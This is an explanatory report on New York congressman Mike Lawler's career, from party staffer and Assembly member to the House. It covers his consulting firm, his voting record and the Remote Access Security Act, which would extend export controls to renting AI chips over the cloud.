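# Mike Lawler's political career and his work on China and AI policy

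## Party staff, political consultant and state Assembly member, 2009–2022

Mike Lawler is a Republican politician who has represented New York's 17th congressional district (NY-17), a closely divided district in the lower Hudson Valley north of New York City, since January 2023. He lost re-election to the Democrat Cait Conley on 3 November 2026 and leaves office in January 2027. The Office of Congressman Mike Lawler's *About* page lists him as a member of the House committees on Financial Services and Foreign Affairs. As a member of those committees, he wrote bills on China and artificial intelligence. Nothing in his earlier career suggested he would work on these subjects. He was a party official, then a campaign consultant and lobbyist, and then served one term in the New York State Assembly.

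### How a bill becomes law

Voters elect the whole House of Representatives every two years, and each two-year period is one numbered Congress. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027.

A member who wants to change the law introduces a bill, which goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on to the full House. It can also do nothing, and most bills never get past this stage. A bill that passes the House goes to the Senate, which has committees of its own, and both chambers must approve the same text before it reaches the President. The President then signs or vetoes it, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it.

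Any bill that has not got through all of this when the Congress ends lapses. A sponsor who still wants it has to introduce it again in the next Congress, under a new number, and start over in committee. (This is why one of Lawler's bills on AI chips has two numbers.)

In his first term in Congress, Lawler introduced 58 bills, of which seven passed the House and one became law. These figures come from the NRCC's *ICYMI* (2025), a press release in which the House Republicans' campaign committee praised him as the most effective first-term member.

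New York's state legislature, which meets in Albany, makes only state law. It passes bills in a similar way to Congress, with the Assembly and the state Senate as the two chambers and the governor in the President's role.

### Party, county and town posts

Lawler grew up in Suffern, in Rockland County, and graduated from Manhattan College in the Bronx in 2009 with a degree in accounting and finance. That year he joined the New York Republican State Committee, the party's statewide organisation, as special assistant to the chairman. He was its executive director from 2011 to 2014.

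In 2014 Lawler managed Rob Astorino's campaign for governor. Astorino, the elected executive of Westchester County, lost to the Democratic incumbent, Andrew Cuomo. Lawler then joined Astorino's county staff. Voteview's *Michael Lawler*, which reprints his entry in Congress's biographical directory, dates that job to 2015–2016, and his congressional campaign's biography, *Meet Mike*, gives his title as senior adviser. He was a delegate for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican national convention. From 2018 to 2020 he was deputy supervisor of Orangetown, a town in Rockland County where the supervisor heads the government.

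### Checkmate Strategies

Lawler also had a business during his time in the town post. In 2018 he and Chris Russell, a Republican consultant, founded Checkmate Strategies, which did campaign work for candidates and lobbied for interest groups. The New Jersey Globe, a news site that covers the state's politics, described it as a New Jersey firm run by Russell and reported in February 2020 that it had won three Reed Awards, which are campaign industry prizes.

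The *Financial Disclosure Report* (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2022), which Lawler filed as a candidate in July 2022, is the best guide to the firm's clients. He declared a 50% stake in the firm and named 26 clients that had each paid more than $5,000. The 22 he listed under political consulting include the state Republican committee he had once run, its former chairman Ed Cox, the Republican committees of Rockland County and Orangetown, candidates for sheriff, district attorney and judge in New York, several candidates for the New Jersey legislature, and two political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections), America First PAC and Win PA PAC. The other four were lobbying clients: New Yorkers for Affordable Energy (which campaigned for natural gas), ELEC 825, 17 Forward 86 and Lawler Environmental Group.

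In 2021, his first year in the Assembly, Lawler earned $160,405 from the firm Checkmate and $101,335 as a legislator. New York allows legislators to hold outside jobs as long as they report the income and do not lobby the state, and Lawler stopped lobbying when he took office.

In October 2022, a few weeks before the congressional election, City & State's *Mike Lawler's congressional campaign is paying his own consulting firm* (2022) reported that Lawler's own campaigns were also clients of Checkmate and had paid it more than $200,000 since 2020. His Assembly campaign paid about $110,000 for fundraising and for print and digital advertising, and his congressional campaign paid $94,000 for items such as public relations, printing, postage and research.

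His spokesman, William O'Reilly, replied that Lawler had consulted lawyers first and had then told the firm's accountants to "firewall him from any profits resulting from his campaign". O'Reilly added that Lawler had never made money from his own campaigns. The law allows candidates to hire a business they partly own if they pay the market rate for genuine campaign work, and as far as City & State could tell, Lawler's spending met that test. Blair Horner, director of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a good-government organisation, wanted much tighter rules in general but thought such spending acceptable where the candidate was not enriching himself or his friends.

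So the main dispute is whether the firewall worked, which can't be determined from the public filings. The federal form lists Lawler's income from Checkmate as a single total, not broken down by client. Even if the firewall worked perfectly, he would have benefited somewhat, because his campaigns' money helped sustain a company he half owned.

The matter outlived the 2022 election. Lawler still declared the 50% stake in August 2023, by then a member of Congress, in the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2023). In 2026 Politico and the New York Times went back over the firm's accounts with groups that Lawler had led. Raw Story's *New scandal rocks MAGA's most vulnerable congressman*, which retells Politico's findings, has the particulars:

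- New Yorkers for Affordable Energy paid Checkmate $97,000 for lobbying in 2019 and 2020, while Lawler was both the group's director and its registered lobbyist.
- 17 Forward 86, an economic development group that he also led, paid $95,000 for lobbying.
- The Orangetown Republican Committee paid more than $26,000 for mailers and consulting between 2019 and 2021, while he chaired it.

*New York Times Highlights Mike Lawler’s “Complex and Lucrative Web” of Self-Dealing*, a press release from the Democrats' House campaign committee (DCCC) on the Times's reporting, put the total at more than $720,000. "Self-dealing" is the committee's term, and the committee was trying to unseat him. Lawler's answer, as in 2022, was that he was "internally firewalled" from the profits. That answer was about his campaigns. The payments from the advocacy groups raise a separate question, because the man who ran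 those groups also owned half of the firm they paid.

### The 2020 Assembly race and fusion voting

Lawler first ran for office in 2020, against Ellen Jaffee, the Democratic incumbent in the Assembly's 97th district in Rockland County. Looking back on that decision in a May 2022 statement, printed in the Rockland County Times' *Assemblyman Mike Lawler announces Congressional Run in New Yorks's 17th District* (2022), he blamed "one party rule in Albany" for high taxes, heavy spending, corruption and the state's "disastrous cashless bail law". The law, which took effect in January 2020, ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

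He won by 2,577 votes. New York allows fusion voting, in which a candidate can run on several parties' ballot lines and add the votes together. Each voter marks the candidate on only one line. Lawler had four lines and Jaffee had one.

| Candidate | Ballot line | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Lawler | Republican | 26,527 |
| Mike Lawler | Conservative | 2,697 |
| Mike Lawler | Serve America Movement (SAM) | 397 |
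| Mike Lawler | Independence | 315 |
| **Mike Lawler** | **All four lines** | **29,936** |
| **Ellen Jaffee** | **Democratic** | **27,359** |

On the Republican line alone, Lawler trailed Jaffee by 832 votes. He also ran on the line of the Conservative Party, a small party to the right of the Republicans, and his votes there exceeded his margin of victory by 120. The Conservative Party may have won him the seat.

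The conclusion doesn't follow, because the count shows which line people marked, not what they would have done without it. If the Conservative line had been absent and each of its 2,697 voters had either skipped the race or chosen Lawler on another line, he would have needed only 121 of them, fewer than one in twenty, to win. If the rest had all voted for Jaffee instead of skipping the race, which would have been odd for people who had chosen the Conservative line, he would have needed 1,409, a little over half.

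If the Conservatives had run their own candidate instead of endorsing Lawler, that candidate might have taken votes from him, but would have had to keep nearly all of those 2,697 votes to defeat him. Some people may also have backed Lawler only because they could do so without voting on the Republican line, and the returns don't show how many. The endorsement probably helped him, but he probably would have won without it. The Democratic vote changed more, with Jaffee's share almost 18 percentage points lower than at the previous election.

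### A term in the minority

Lawler took his seat in the Assembly in January 2021, when his party had little power there. Democrats had held the Assembly since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s and the state Senate since 2019, according to NY1's *New York lawmakers approved more than 1,000 bills* (2022). They did not need Republican votes to pass bills, and 1,007 bills passed both chambers in 2022.

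*Assemblyman Lawler is Sworn In to Office* (2021), an announcement printed in the Hudson Valley Press, lists his committee posts. He became ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, on the governmental operations committee and joined the committees on ageing, banks, education and housing. He promised to seek more state aid for Rockland's schools and transit, lower taxes, help for small businesses hurt by the pandemic, and repeal of the bail law.

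Lawler spent much of his first year in the Assembly on school funding. In February 2021 he introduced a bill to change the regional cost index, a part of the state's school aid formula that is meant to reflect local costs. He argued that the state treated Rockland's schools like upstate districts even though their costs were closer to those on Long Island and in New York City. News 12's *Lawmaker introduces bill to help fund Rockland County schools* (2021) reported his estimate that the change could bring them more than $11 million a year, at a time when seven of the county's eight districts faced combined cuts of more than $6.5 million.

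That May, Lawler introduced the Education, Equity and Choice Act. He wanted to move decisions about services for private school pupils, and the funding for them, from local public school boards to the state education department. New York school districts must provide these pupils with some services, such as busing, textbooks and special education. In East Ramapo, a Rockland district, private school pupils, most of them at yeshivas (Orthodox Jewish schools), outnumbered public school pupils three to one. Lawler wrote one version of the bill for the whole state and another only for districts where at least 65% of pupils attended private schools, according to News 12's *Bill aims to remove money for private schools from public school revenue* (2021).

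Lawler also proposed a property tax exemption of either 10% or 100% for Rockland's volunteer firefighters with five years of active service, along with a $250 million statewide training fund, according to News 12's *New legislation aims to help Rockland County first responders* (2022). He sponsored another bill to let small businesses save tax-deferred money for equipment and better premises. Its only co-sponsor was another Republican, and it failed in June 2022 when the Ways and Means Committee held it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*.

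Lawler spoke for his party against the Assembly majority on crime. In April 2021, the Assembly voted to let people vote as soon as they left prison on parole. Lawler called the idea "insane" and said it would give the vote to "cop-killers and child rapists", according to Rockland Report's *Assemblyman Lawler Slams Bill to Give Former Prisoners Right to Vote* (2021).

He did work with Democrats on smaller matters. He was the only co-sponsor of a bill by Kenneth Zebrowski, a Democrat, on enforcing fire and building codes. Smith & Moses, a site that tracks legislation in Albany, lists the bill as still in committee. BillSponsor's *Michael Lawler* shows him as a co-sponsor of several bills that became law in December 2022, including one on insurance cover for the early detection of colorectal cancer and another requiring electricity companies to restore power first to police, fire and ambulance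 services. That month he also voted against a bill on legislators' pay.

*Rep. Mike Lawler*, a later promotional biography on the site of the conservative radio programme Wilkow Majority, says he "passed more bills than any other member of his conference", meaning the Assembly's Republicans. No independent count turned up to confirm or contradict this. The claim may well be true without meaning much, since local bills are the easiest kind for a minority member to pass. The last items under his name in *Mike Lawler*, a page on Open States, another legislative tracker, are of that kind: a study of a state road in Orangetown, the naming of a stretch of highway, and one man's membership in the police and fire pension system. His campaign also credits him with "historic funding increases" for Hudson Valley schools, but his part in these is hard to isolate because the governor and the Democratic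 leaders of the two chambers settle school aid in the state budget.

A search of legislative trackers and local news found no bill, resolution or statement on technology policy or China from his two years in Albany. The search did not cover every bill he sponsored, so it could have missed a minor one. The closest result was a resolution, listed by Smith & Moses, that commended Pfizer for its part in the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine.

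In May 2022, less than a year and a half after joining the Assembly, Lawler announced that he would run for Congress in the newly redrawn NY-17 against Sean Patrick Maloney, the congressman who chaired the House Democrats' campaign committee. Lawler narrowly beat him in November.

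## Election to the House, committee seats and voting record, 2022–2025

### The 2022 race against Sean Patrick Maloney

In the spring of 2022 a New York judge threw out the state legislature's new congressional map, and on 16 May a court-appointed special master released a draft replacement. Soon afterward Maloney, who represented the 18th district, announced that he would run in the neighboring NY-17 instead, because its new boundaries included his home and many of the communities he already represented. The Intercept (2022) printed his statement and suggested that no politician in American history had switched districts more selfishly. The new seat also looked safer for a Democrat than his old one, according to News 12's *Sen. Biaggi to challenge Rep. Maloney in NY's 17th Congressional District*.

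Mondaire Jones, a first-term Democrat, already represented NY-17. Jones chose not to run against Maloney in a primary, ran instead for an open seat in New York City and lost. Maloney beat Alessandra Biaggi, a state senator, in the Democratic primary in August. Lawler won the Republican primary with 76% of the vote.

Lawler campaigned on crime, inflation and fentanyl. He blamed the Biden administration's border policy for the opioid crisis, a theory that experts had debunked, according to City & State's *Sean Patrick Maloney’s long fall* (2022). Maloney focused on abortion rights and gun safety and turned to crime only in the last days, with an advertisement in which a police officer vouched for him. Two Democratic consultants told City & State afterwards that Maloney's national job running the campaign committee had hurt him. Hank Sheinkopf thought he had cared more about his national standing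 than about local issues, and Jack O'Donnell said the job took time away from the district.

New York's 17th Congressional District had about 70,000 more registered Democrats than Republicans, and the two parties together spent more than $20 million there, according to The Examiner News' *Lawler Holds on to Defeat Maloney in 17th Congressional District*. Lawler won by 2,639 votes, 141,721 to 139,082, or less than one percentage point. Maloney was chairman of the House Democrats' campaign committee, and no one in that position had lost his own seat since 1980.

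Maloney's mistakes probably don't fully explain Lawler's result. In 2022, Lee Zeldin, the Republican candidate for governor, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic senator, each won the district by about four points, based on its present lines, which differ slightly from those used that year. Lawler's result fell between those two. Enough voters split their tickets that either party could have won the seat.

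### Re-election in 2024 and the governorship

Jones tried to win back the seat in 2024, entering the race 16 months before the election (Roll Call, *Mondaire Jones looking for comeback in New York*, 2023). Lawler beat him by 23,946 votes, 197,845 to 173,899. Kamala Harris carried NY-17 over Donald Trump by about one point on the same day, and only two other Republicans won House seats in districts she carried.

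In 2022, fusion voting let Maloney also run on the ballot line of the left-wing Working Families Party, which brought him 8,083 votes. In 2024, Anthony Frascone, not Jones, held that line and took 7,530 votes. Lawler would still have won by more than 16,000 votes if all of Frascone's votes had gone to Jones. Thousands of people must have voted for both Lawler and Harris, so the 2024 result is much better evidence of Lawler's own appeal than the 2022 result.

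By then the press was discussing him as a possible candidate for governor in 2026. He could not run for both offices, and in July 2025 he announced that he would seek re-election to the House.

### Committee seats and export controls

In January 2023 the House put Lawler on two committees. One was Financial Services, which deals with banks, securities, insurance and housing. Legisletter, a website for writing to elected officials, lists him on that committee's subcommittees for capital markets and for housing and insurance. In his second term he was also the committee's vice chair for communications, promoting its work to the public.

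The other committee, Foreign Affairs, is the one that matters for his later work on technology. When he joined, he said, "We must not hesitate to stand up to Chinese and Russian aggression." The statement, printed in Hudson Valley Press' *Lawler to Serve On Foreign Affairs Committee* (2023), also mentioned Ukraine, the Middle East and Iran.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over them, although the Commerce Department issues most of the licences for civilian technology. *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) assigns the subject to the full committee rather than to any of its seven subcommittees. This jurisdiction includes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute for goods with both civilian and military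 uses.

In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls. Lawler also sat on the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks and shares many subjects with Senate Banking but does not handle export controls.

Lawler's committee seat gave him a vote in committee on export control bills, including his own Remote Access Security Act, which covers the use of American AI chips over a network. He could have introduced such bills without the seat, since any member can introduce a bill on any subject. To become law, they must then get through a Senate committee, where he has no vote.

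### The Middle East and North Africa Subcommittee

Lawler became chairman of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on the Middle East and North Africa in January 2025, at the start of his second term. In his office's announcement, *Congressman Lawler Named Chairman of Middle East and North Africa Subcommittee* (2025), he listed his aims as strengthening relations with Israel, standing up to Iran and reducing Chinese influence in the region.

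Each subcommittee oversees part of the State Department in addition to the area in its name. Lawler's oversaw the Bureau of Counterterrorism and the bureaus under the Under Secretary for Management, who is responsible for matters such as staffing, buildings and security. It did not have jurisdiction over export controls. A subcommittee can hold hearings and report on bills that the committee's chairman refers to it, but the chairman can take back any matter.

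Most of Lawler's visible work was in hearings. In May 2025 he held one on whether the counterterrorism bureau was doing its job. In his opening statement, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Middle East and North Africa Subcommittee Chairman Lawler Delivers Opening Remarks* (2025), he said Iran had exported an estimated 587 million barrels of oil in 2024, almost 11% more than the year before, and asked how the bureau was disrupting the trade. He also asked why Morocco and Lebanon received similar amounts of American military financing when they faced different threats. He wanted the bureau to work with other agencies, including the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls.

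At an April 2026 hearing on the diplomats who help American companies sell abroad, Lawler asked whether the government trained and promoted them in ways that rewarded this work. POPVOX's *Middle East and North Africa Subcommittee (Committee on Foreign Affairs)* lists the subcommittee's hearings later that year on the Abraham Accords, which opened formal relations between Israel and several Arab states, and on the Houthis in Yemen.

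In May 2023 Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed what became Lawler's best-known bill on Israel. American law already bars companies from joining foreign governments' boycotts of friendly countries, and the bill would extend the ban to boycotts organised by international bodies such as the United Nations. Republican leaders planned a House vote in May 2025 but cancelled it after conservatives objected that the bill would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. During the 2026 war with Iran, Lawler opposed resolutions to limit the fighting until Congress consented, and he voted against one of them that June.

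### What the rankings measure

Lawler's press releases routinely call him "one of the most bipartisan members of Congress". His office's *Lawler Earns Top Marks For Bipartisanship in the 119th Congress* (2026) cites as evidence his fourth-place ranking in the House for bipartisanship, his rankings as the most effective first-term member and eighth most effective overall, and an "A" from the Bridge Grades project.

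The fourth place comes from the Bipartisan Index, which the Lugar Center, a policy institute, publishes with Georgetown University. Half of a member's score depends on how often their own bills attract co-sponsors from the other party, and half on how often they co-sponsor the other party's bills. Resolutions and ceremonial bills, such as those naming post offices, don't count.

The Lugar Center's *The Bipartisan Index* also leaves out votes, on the ground that procedure often affects how members vote, while sponsoring a bill is a considered decision. It warns that bipartisanship is not the same as centrism. This is reasonable, but a member could write dozens of bills with Democrats, vote with Republicans on every major question and still rank near the top.

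The ranking also covers less time than the press release suggests. Lawler's office describes it as his rank "during the 118th Congress", but the McCourt School of Public Policy's *The Lugar Center and McCourt School release latest bipartisan index rankings* reports it for 2023 alone. The Lugar Center treats single-year scores as interim.

In *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025), Volden and Wiseman, the two directors of the Center for Effective Lawmaking, scored House members by combining 15 measures of how many bills each member sponsored, how far the bills got and how substantial they were. The score does not measure bipartisanship. The average House member scores 1.0. Lawler scored 4.152, the sixth-highest score among House Republicans and the highest of any first-term member. His score is more impressive because he held no chairmanship at the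 time, while seven of the top ten Republicans chaired committees or subcommittees.

Lawler's rank of "eighth overall" comes from merging the Republican and Democratic lists. The arithmetic is right, but Volden and Wiseman call a joint ranking "inappropriate" because members of the majority party have a large advantage. In that Congress, the average Republican scored 1.44 and the average Democrat 0.55. Lawler scored almost three times the Republican average, which was a good result to report even without the joint ranking.

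Lawler's office and the Center also disagree about how many of his bills became law. Both count one that passed on its own, but the office adds five that passed inside larger packages, while the Center adds one. The Center gives credit only when a large part of a bill's text ends up in the law, so the office may have used a looser test.

Bridge Grades ranked Lawler sixth of 424 House members for January 2025 to June 2026, a period the other two rankings don't cover. Its ranking is not fully independent evidence. Thompson (2026) explained that it also relies heavily on who sponsors bills with whom, and that it adds credit for things such as making fewer personal attacks.

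### Votes with and against his party

Lawler broke with his party on 18.6% of "party unity" votes in 2024 and 9% in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). These are votes on which most Republicans opposed most Democrats. His share was the third highest among House Republicans in both years.

Lawler's rank stayed the same, but his rate of dissent halved to 9% in 2025, or about 23 of that year's 254 unity votes. The average House Republican dissented about 5% of the time. Lawler's rate fell partly because the presidency changed hands, and the House voted on different things once Trump was back in office. The rate for Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who led the list both times, also fell, by about a third, from 28.1% to 18.9%. Frequent dissent doesn't prove that a member is moderate, since Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a libertarian who often thinks his party spends too much,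 ranked second in 2025.

The percentages count all votes equally, but some of Lawler's votes mattered far more than others. In October 2023, after the House removed Kevin McCarthy as Speaker, Republicans nominated Jim Jordan, a hard-line conservative from Ohio whose score on the 2023 Bipartisan Index was the lowest in the House. Lawler was one of 18 Republicans who voted against Jordan on all three ballots, and Jordan's bid failed. Earlier that year, Lawler was one of five Republicans who voted against a "Parents' Bill of Rights" that he had co-sponsored, because of an amendment that he said "unnecessarily targeted" transgender children. He was less consistent on Adam Schiff, a Democrat who had led investigations of Trump. In June 2023, he helped block a motion to censure Schiff, then voted for a censure a week later.

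Lawler's longest fight with his party was over the state and local tax deduction. The deduction lets taxpayers subtract state and local taxes from their federally taxable income, but the Republican tax law of 2017 capped it at $10,000. The cap hurts places with high incomes and high property taxes, such as NY-17. Lawler named the deduction as a priority when he won the seat in 2022.

Lawler got his chance to raise the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes in 2025, when Congress took up the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law extended Trump's tax cuts and reduced spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Trump backed a cap of $30,000. Lawler and other Republicans from high-tax states held out for a higher one, and at a meeting in May Trump told him, "End it, Mike, just end it." The final law set the cap at $40,000, lowered it for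 people earning over $500,000, and scheduled its return to $10,000 in 2030.

Republicans gave Lawler much of what he wanted in return for his vote. The House passed its first version of the bill that May by 215 to 214, so he could have stopped it on his own. He voted for the final version on 3 July, which no Democrat in either chamber supported.

Democrats' usual criticism of Lawler was that he sided with his party on the most important votes, and this vote is their strongest evidence. His fight with Trump over the deduction, a tax break for his own district, does little to weaken that evidence, because he then supported the rest of a law that every Democrat opposed. The Bipartisan Index and the effectiveness scores do not rebut the criticism either, because they are not based on how members vote.

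Lawler defended the bill at a town hall in Putnam County that June. When people doubted his independence, he generally replied that voters had sent him to Washington "to solve problems" and that he would work with anyone who helped. He continued to break with his party after July 2025. Late that year he was one of four House Republicans to oppose a bill making it a crime to provide gender-affirming care to minors, which he called "a clear overreach of federal authority", though he also voted to stop Medicaid from paying for such care. In April 2026 he and five other Republicans joined the Democrats in voting to protect about 350,000 Haitian immigrants from deportation, against Trump's wishes.

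## China policy and the bill on renting AI chips through the cloud, 2023–2026

Lawler's work on China and AI began in 2023, his first year in Congress, with the CLOUD AI Act ("Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence"). Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, led the bill and introduced it with Lawler, Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett and Georgia Republican Rich McCormick. The Commerce Department had already barred exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use those chips over the internet. The bill aimed to stop them.

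In a statement printed in Monsey Scoop's *Rep. Lawler Joins Colleagues In Introducing Cloud Ai Act*, Lawler said the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was using the hardware for military purposes. He also spoke of preventing "intellectual property theft", but this described the problem loosely, because a company that rents a chip pays for computing time and does not get the chip's design.

In April 2024 the same four members introduced a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, with Lawler as lead sponsor. Remote access means using a controlled item, such as a chip in a data centre, over a network without taking possession of it. Lawler called China "our number one geopolitical foe" in a statement quoted by the trade newsletter WTTL, and warned that it was working in unison with Russia, Iran and North Korea.

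### The gap in export law

ECRA lets the government control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out computing power did not clearly fit any of these. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS treated shipping hardware abroad or letting a foreigner download software as an export, but not letting a foreigner use software on an American server, as long as the foreigner received no code or controlled technology.

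BIS kept some power over rentals. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for AI training could require a licence if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. But an ordinary commercial rental needed no licence.

Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants to use 5,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Before November 2026, its options looked like this:

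1. It could try to buy the chips for a data centre in China. The seller would need a licence, and BIS would normally refuse.
2. It could try to buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore. The seller would still need a licence, because since November 2023 the requirement has also applied to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
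3. It could wait for a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent to buy the chips. In practice, that sale needed no licence.
4. It could then rent the chips from the Singaporean company over the internet. The chips would stay in Singapore, so BIS would see no export and would not require a licence for ordinary commercial use.

Despite the bar on buying, BIS has since 15 January 2026 considered applications to sell some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case and under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition is that the parties have safeguards on remote access.

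Megaspeed International, a real data centre company in Singapore, is in much the same position as the Singaporean company in the example. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that this would raise China's total supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026, which implies a supply equal to roughly 1.1 million H100s without the rentals. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those reports, but even half as much rented computing power would be a large gap in the export controls.

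### What the bill would change

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. The version that passed the House in 2026 defines remote access as access to an item under US export jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection" from a location "other than where the item is physically located". The access must be "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis".

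For access to meet the definition, the Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the item's use "could pose a serious risk" to American national security or foreign policy.

In the example, the bill would change the fourth step. BIS could require a licence before the Beijing company rented the chips, even though they never left Singapore. It could penalise the company for using the chips without a licence and the data centre for providing the access. Carelessness could be enough to bring a rental within the definition, but the bill would not make it easier to convict anyone of a crime.

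The bill would restrict rentals only after the Secretary found a serious risk and BIS wrote regulations. Commerce would also have to tell the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee what risk the regulations addressed, how they addressed it and how they might affect the American economy, but it would not need the committees' approval. The bill sets no deadline for these steps, so an administration that did not want to restrict rentals could leave the power unused.

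### Two passages through the House

The House passed the first version, H.R. 8152, in 2024. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* shows that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill got no further before that Congress ended.

Lawler reintroduced the bill on 7 April 2025 as H.R. 2683, with Crockett as the Democratic co-lead. Two days later, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. In *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), published by his office, Lawler said that the United States had stopped physical exports of sensitive chips but China could still reach them "through cloud technologies".

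The bill reached the House floor nine months later, on 12 January 2026, under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler argued that export controls "are only as strong as the weakest link" and that Congress had written them without allowing for changes in technology. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

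Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who co-sponsored the bill, told the House that it covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate's version has that limit, but the House bill covered any "foreign person". Some members may therefore have thought they were voting for a narrower power than the one they passed.

Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who spoke for the Democrats, supported the bill and used much of his time to attack Trump. He said Trump had rescinded President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The rule was a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also addressed remote access. Amo also accused Trump of loosening controls on chip sales for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

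Lawler did not answer either charge in his closing speech, although he chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Middle East. The Gulf sales are relevant to his bill because Chinese companies could try to rent chips in data centres there too. His silence doesn't show whether he approved of the sales, since he was trying to get as many votes as possible from both parties and an argument about Trump would not have helped.

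Nobody spoke against the bill. It passed 369–22, with 39 members not voting, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2026). All 22 opponents were Republicans, including Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Lauren Boebert.

No one explained the 22 votes against the bill during the debate. But 20 of the 22 members also voted against the next bill that evening, which extended duty-free treatment for imports from certain African countries. They may have disliked passing bills by this fast procedure, opposed new government powers over trade, or habitually voted no. The overlap makes it less likely that they shared an objection to chip controls in particular, but doesn't rule it out.

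### The Senate version and the objections

The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had already introduced a Senate bill with the same name, S. 3519, in December 2025. Senator Dave McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives three examples of the uses that worried them:

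- surveillance that undermines human rights
- training AI models for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction or automated cyberattacks
- access to tools for offensive hacking

The senators' bill is narrower than Lawler's in three ways. It is limited to certain countries, it covers a narrower range of cloud services, and it applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, where BIS sets out the technical specifications and licence requirements of sensitive goods. Lawler's bill covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary products not on the list.

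The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, divides cloud computing into three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, a customer rents the basic machines and runs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the tools for building and running programs. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as email or an AI chatbot.

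The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. IAPS argues that this is too narrow, because a Chinese company could avoid the control by training the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. It wants the Senate to add platforms and keep the bill limited to listed items. This would be a sensible fix, because the security risk comes from the computing power, and it makes little difference who manages the software.

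Lawler's bill has the opposite problem of being too broad. Its definition appears to cover software as a service, and IAPS warns that an overly broad law could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Baker McKenzie reads the bill's national-security test as a sign that it might not affect every cloud service. That protection is fairly weak, because the Secretary who wants to restrict a service also decides whether it meets the test, and only has to find that its use "could" pose a serious risk.

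AI models are the hardest case. The Secretary of Commerce told the American AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. IAPS could not tell whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving the underlying files. Anthropic presumably thought it did, because it shut off access. Lawler's bill would give BIS clear authority over such online use. IAPS does not think Congress must avoid granting that authority, but wants it carefully limited if granted.

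Cloud companies have a more practical objection. Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell, wrote that the bill could significantly disrupt their compliance work, which for nearly twenty years had assumed that selling computing power was not an export. They would need to check more carefully who their customers were and record individual transactions. Supporters accept that burden as part of the policy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a foreign policy advocacy group, calls for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The burden would depend mostly on the regulations, since a rule for large clusters of AI chips would affect far fewer customers than a rule for software.

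Data centres could also lose Chinese customers, who pay a great deal of rent if the estimate of 670,000 H100s is roughly right. The data centres would lose less of that rent if other customers took the chips. Supporters of the controls can also reply that the United States already gives up some chip sales for security reasons, and that the same reasoning applies to renting chips.

In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a lighter measure called the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers linked to foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Current law generally stops them from giving customers' records to the government. The bill would cost companies less than a licensing system,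 but it would depend on their willingness to report their own paying customers.

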